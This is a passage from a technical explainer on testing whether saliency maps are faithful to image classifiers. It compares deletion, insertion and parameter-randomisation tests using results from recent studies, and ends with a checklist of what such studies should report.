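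GEF uses differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to account for such differences. According to the University of Potsdam, this corrects common simplifications, such as treating the model as linear or assuming that a perturbation always has the same effect. Fast-GEF is a faster version.

GEF applies to more than saliency maps. Its benchmarks include text, images and tables, and cover methods as varied as local linear approximations, language models that explain another model in words, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into separate features. This range helps in comparing kinds of explanation, but someone choosing between two saliency methods for a medical classifier still needs results for those methods on that classifier.

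Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) run the benchmarks in *GEF*, the code published with the measure of the same name, using tools from MetaQuantus. MetaQuantus can penalise an accurate test, so a good result from it is limited support for any measure, including GEF.

A better distance measure probably wouldn't be enough to detect the misplaced map, because shifting all the scores by one place doesn't alter how much the map changes. Without a threshold, the user also has to decide how high a score must be for the map to be good enough to use.

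### Maps trained to do well on deletion and insertion

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) ran both kinds of test on a method designed to do well on one of them. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce the saliency map from the classifier's internal activations. During training, Ra-NEM keeps a random number of the highest-scored pixels and replaces the rest with black, a blur or random noise. The second network learns to choose pixels that keep the class probability high. Once trained, it produces a map in about 0.004 seconds, compared with about 13 seconds for RISE.

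They compared nine methods on four classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs for the insertion and deletion tests and 100 for randomisation. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the classifiers. The average ranks are computed from their results for all nine methods. One version of the average rank treats the lowest similarity as best, and the other treats the similarity closest to zero as best.

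| Method | Insertion minus deletion area (high is good) | Map similarity after randomisation | Average rank, lowest best | Average rank, closest to zero best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.051 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.455 | −0.222 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| RISE | 0.422 | −0.017 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 | −0.082 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.016 | 6 | 4.5 |
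| Gradient | 0.294 | 0.075 | 8 | 7 |

The information bottleneck method uses noise to hide as much of the image as it can while keeping the prediction. Its results cover only the three convolutional networks. Both columns use the same maps, which have the best average rank if the lowest similarity is best but drop to joint fifth if zero is the ideal.

A gate avoids the trouble with the negative similarity. All nine similarities are between −0.222 and 0.186, so any threshold above 0.19 keeps every method, and the ranking depends only on the insertion and deletion results. Ra-NEM ranks first on average and on three of the four classifiers, but fifth on VGG16, so someone who uses VGG16 should choose another method.

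Møller and colleagues also checked whether the replacement value affected the ranking. They compared Ra-NEM, RISE and integrated gradients on the ConvNeXt network, using noise, black and a blur, and the order was the same each time. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on which of those three values is used, but Ra-NEM had trained with all of them. A replacement value not used in its training, such as ROAD's mixture of neighbouring pixels, would be a harder test.

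The randomisation result is weaker evidence than it looks. Møller and colleagues conclude from it that Ra-NEM depends on how the classifier works and hasn't learned a shortcut such as outlining the object. But the second network could have learned that shortcut by using the classifier's activations to find the object. If the tester then randomised only the classifier, that network would receive scrambled activations and would probably draw a very different map, which would pass the test despite the shortcut.

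A stricter test would take two classifiers that use different evidence in the same images, such as the digit and shape classifiers of Yona and Greenfeld, and train a new copy of the second network for each. If both copies mark the same object, the method has learned to find objects. If each copy marks the evidence its own classifier uses, the case for the method is much stronger.

Maps trained for these scores may also score well without being faithful to the classifier, as Zhang and McMillan found for maps optimised for insertion. Randomisation wouldn't reveal this, because a pattern that exploits the trained weights will also change when the weights do. Ra-NEM's varied training may make the problem less likely, but Zhang and McMillan's checks would test for it directly.

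### Nine measures, none of which alters the classifier

In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) studied versions of integrated gradients that use a generative model to choose the baseline and draw a curved path from it to the image. They tested whether the generative model was responsible for the good results reported for these methods, using three image datasets, two classifiers and nine measures. Five of the measures perturb the input, three check whether the map falls on the object, and one compares the map with the one for another class. None randomises the classifier's parameters.

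These are some of the averages. The last column gives the similarity of the maps for the two classes.

| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Similarity for another class (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.218 | 0.214 | −0.002 | 0.860 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
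| Integrated gradients, curved path from a flow model | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.585 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

Guided Backpropagation looks better than ordinary integrated gradients on deletion area alone. Its averages cover only ResNet-50, so the comparison is rough. But its map barely changes with the class, and the insertion test also ranks it much lower. The class comparison could serve as a pass/fail test, but the result again depends on the threshold. A limit of 0.90 would exclude Guided Backpropagation but keep Guided Grad-CAM.

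The best method overall averages ordinary integrated gradients over 16 baselines of random noise and needs no generative model. It came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. Its low similarity between classes probably isn't due to noise in the maps. Averaging over 16 baselines should make the maps less noisy than using one, yet the similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.40.

The winning method's lead on the input perturbation measures may be partly due to the replacement value. Kavak and Wachinger filled the removed pixels with the mean colour of the training images. The method's noise baselines average out to mid-grey, which is close to the mean colour of most collections of photographs, whereas ordinary integrated gradients compares the image with black. The replacement colour is therefore closer to the winning method's baselines than to black.

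The study also shows how a total can hide a disagreement. Kavak and Wachinger compared curved paths with straight lines between the same endpoints, and counted statistically significant differences over every measure and every available combination of dataset and classifier. For the flow model, straight lines won 10 comparisons and curved paths won 13, with no clear difference in 25. The result depends heavily on the kind of measure:

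| Measures | Straight line better | No clear difference | Curved path better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five input perturbation measures | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Three measures of location | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Map for another class | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Straight lines made the maps more specific to the class every time, but never did significantly better on input perturbation. Six of the 11 wins for curved paths came from a single measure, so they may be weak evidence for curved paths. With a second generative model, straight lines won 33 comparisons and lost three. Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion that curved paths bring no consistent gain therefore seems right, but the totals for the flow model don't show that the measures disagreed systematically.

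Counting wins also weights each kind of test by its number of measures. With five input perturbation measures and one class comparison, a method could fail the class comparison completely and still win on most of the measures.

### What to report

Readers can apply their own gate, or none, if a study gives them the separate results. A study that uses both tests should state:

- The classifier, the class explained in each image, and the number of images and how the researchers chose them.
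- The settings of the input perturbation test, including patch size, step size, replacement value and order of removal, and whether it follows the raw class score or the probability. *The Price of Freedom* notes that researchers often copy such settings from similar studies, so "standard settings" isn't much of a justification. Results for at least one other replacement value are worth including.
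- Which parameters the researchers altered, in what order, and whether they replaced the weights or added noise to them. Møller and colleagues describe their test both ways, although the two can call for opposite results.
- How they prepared and compared the maps, including the treatment of signs, the scaling and the similarity measure.
- How far the classifier's outputs changed at each stage of randomisation.
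- The results for the controls. These should include random patches and an edge detector for the deletion test, and the chance level of similarity for the randomisation test.
- The number of random seeds, and how much the results varied between seeds and between images.
- The result of each test, before any averaging, and the threshold if there was one.

Statistical tests help when the differences are small. *ICE* compares each explanation with matched random ones and repeats the comparison for several ways of altering the text. If only 3 of 1,000 random maps do better than the real one, the real map's score is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing two saliency methods works better with the difference between their scores on each image, as Kavak and Wachinger do, because deletion areas vary so much from image to image. They also correct for the number of comparisons, since some of 48 tests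 would probably look significant by chance.

The study should then say which claim the results support. For the invented method B, suppose the tester used the mean colour as the replacement value and randomised every layer with five seeds, after which the class scores no longer correlated with the original ones. A reasonable summary would be: "B's maps identify patches whose replacement with the mean colour lowers this classifier's score much faster than random order does (0.25 against 0.45). The maps also depend on the learned parameters, although some similarity remains after randomisation (0.35)." If the tester has computed the chance level for B, it belongs next to the 0.35. Writing only "B is faithful" would not tell a reader what the tester had measured.
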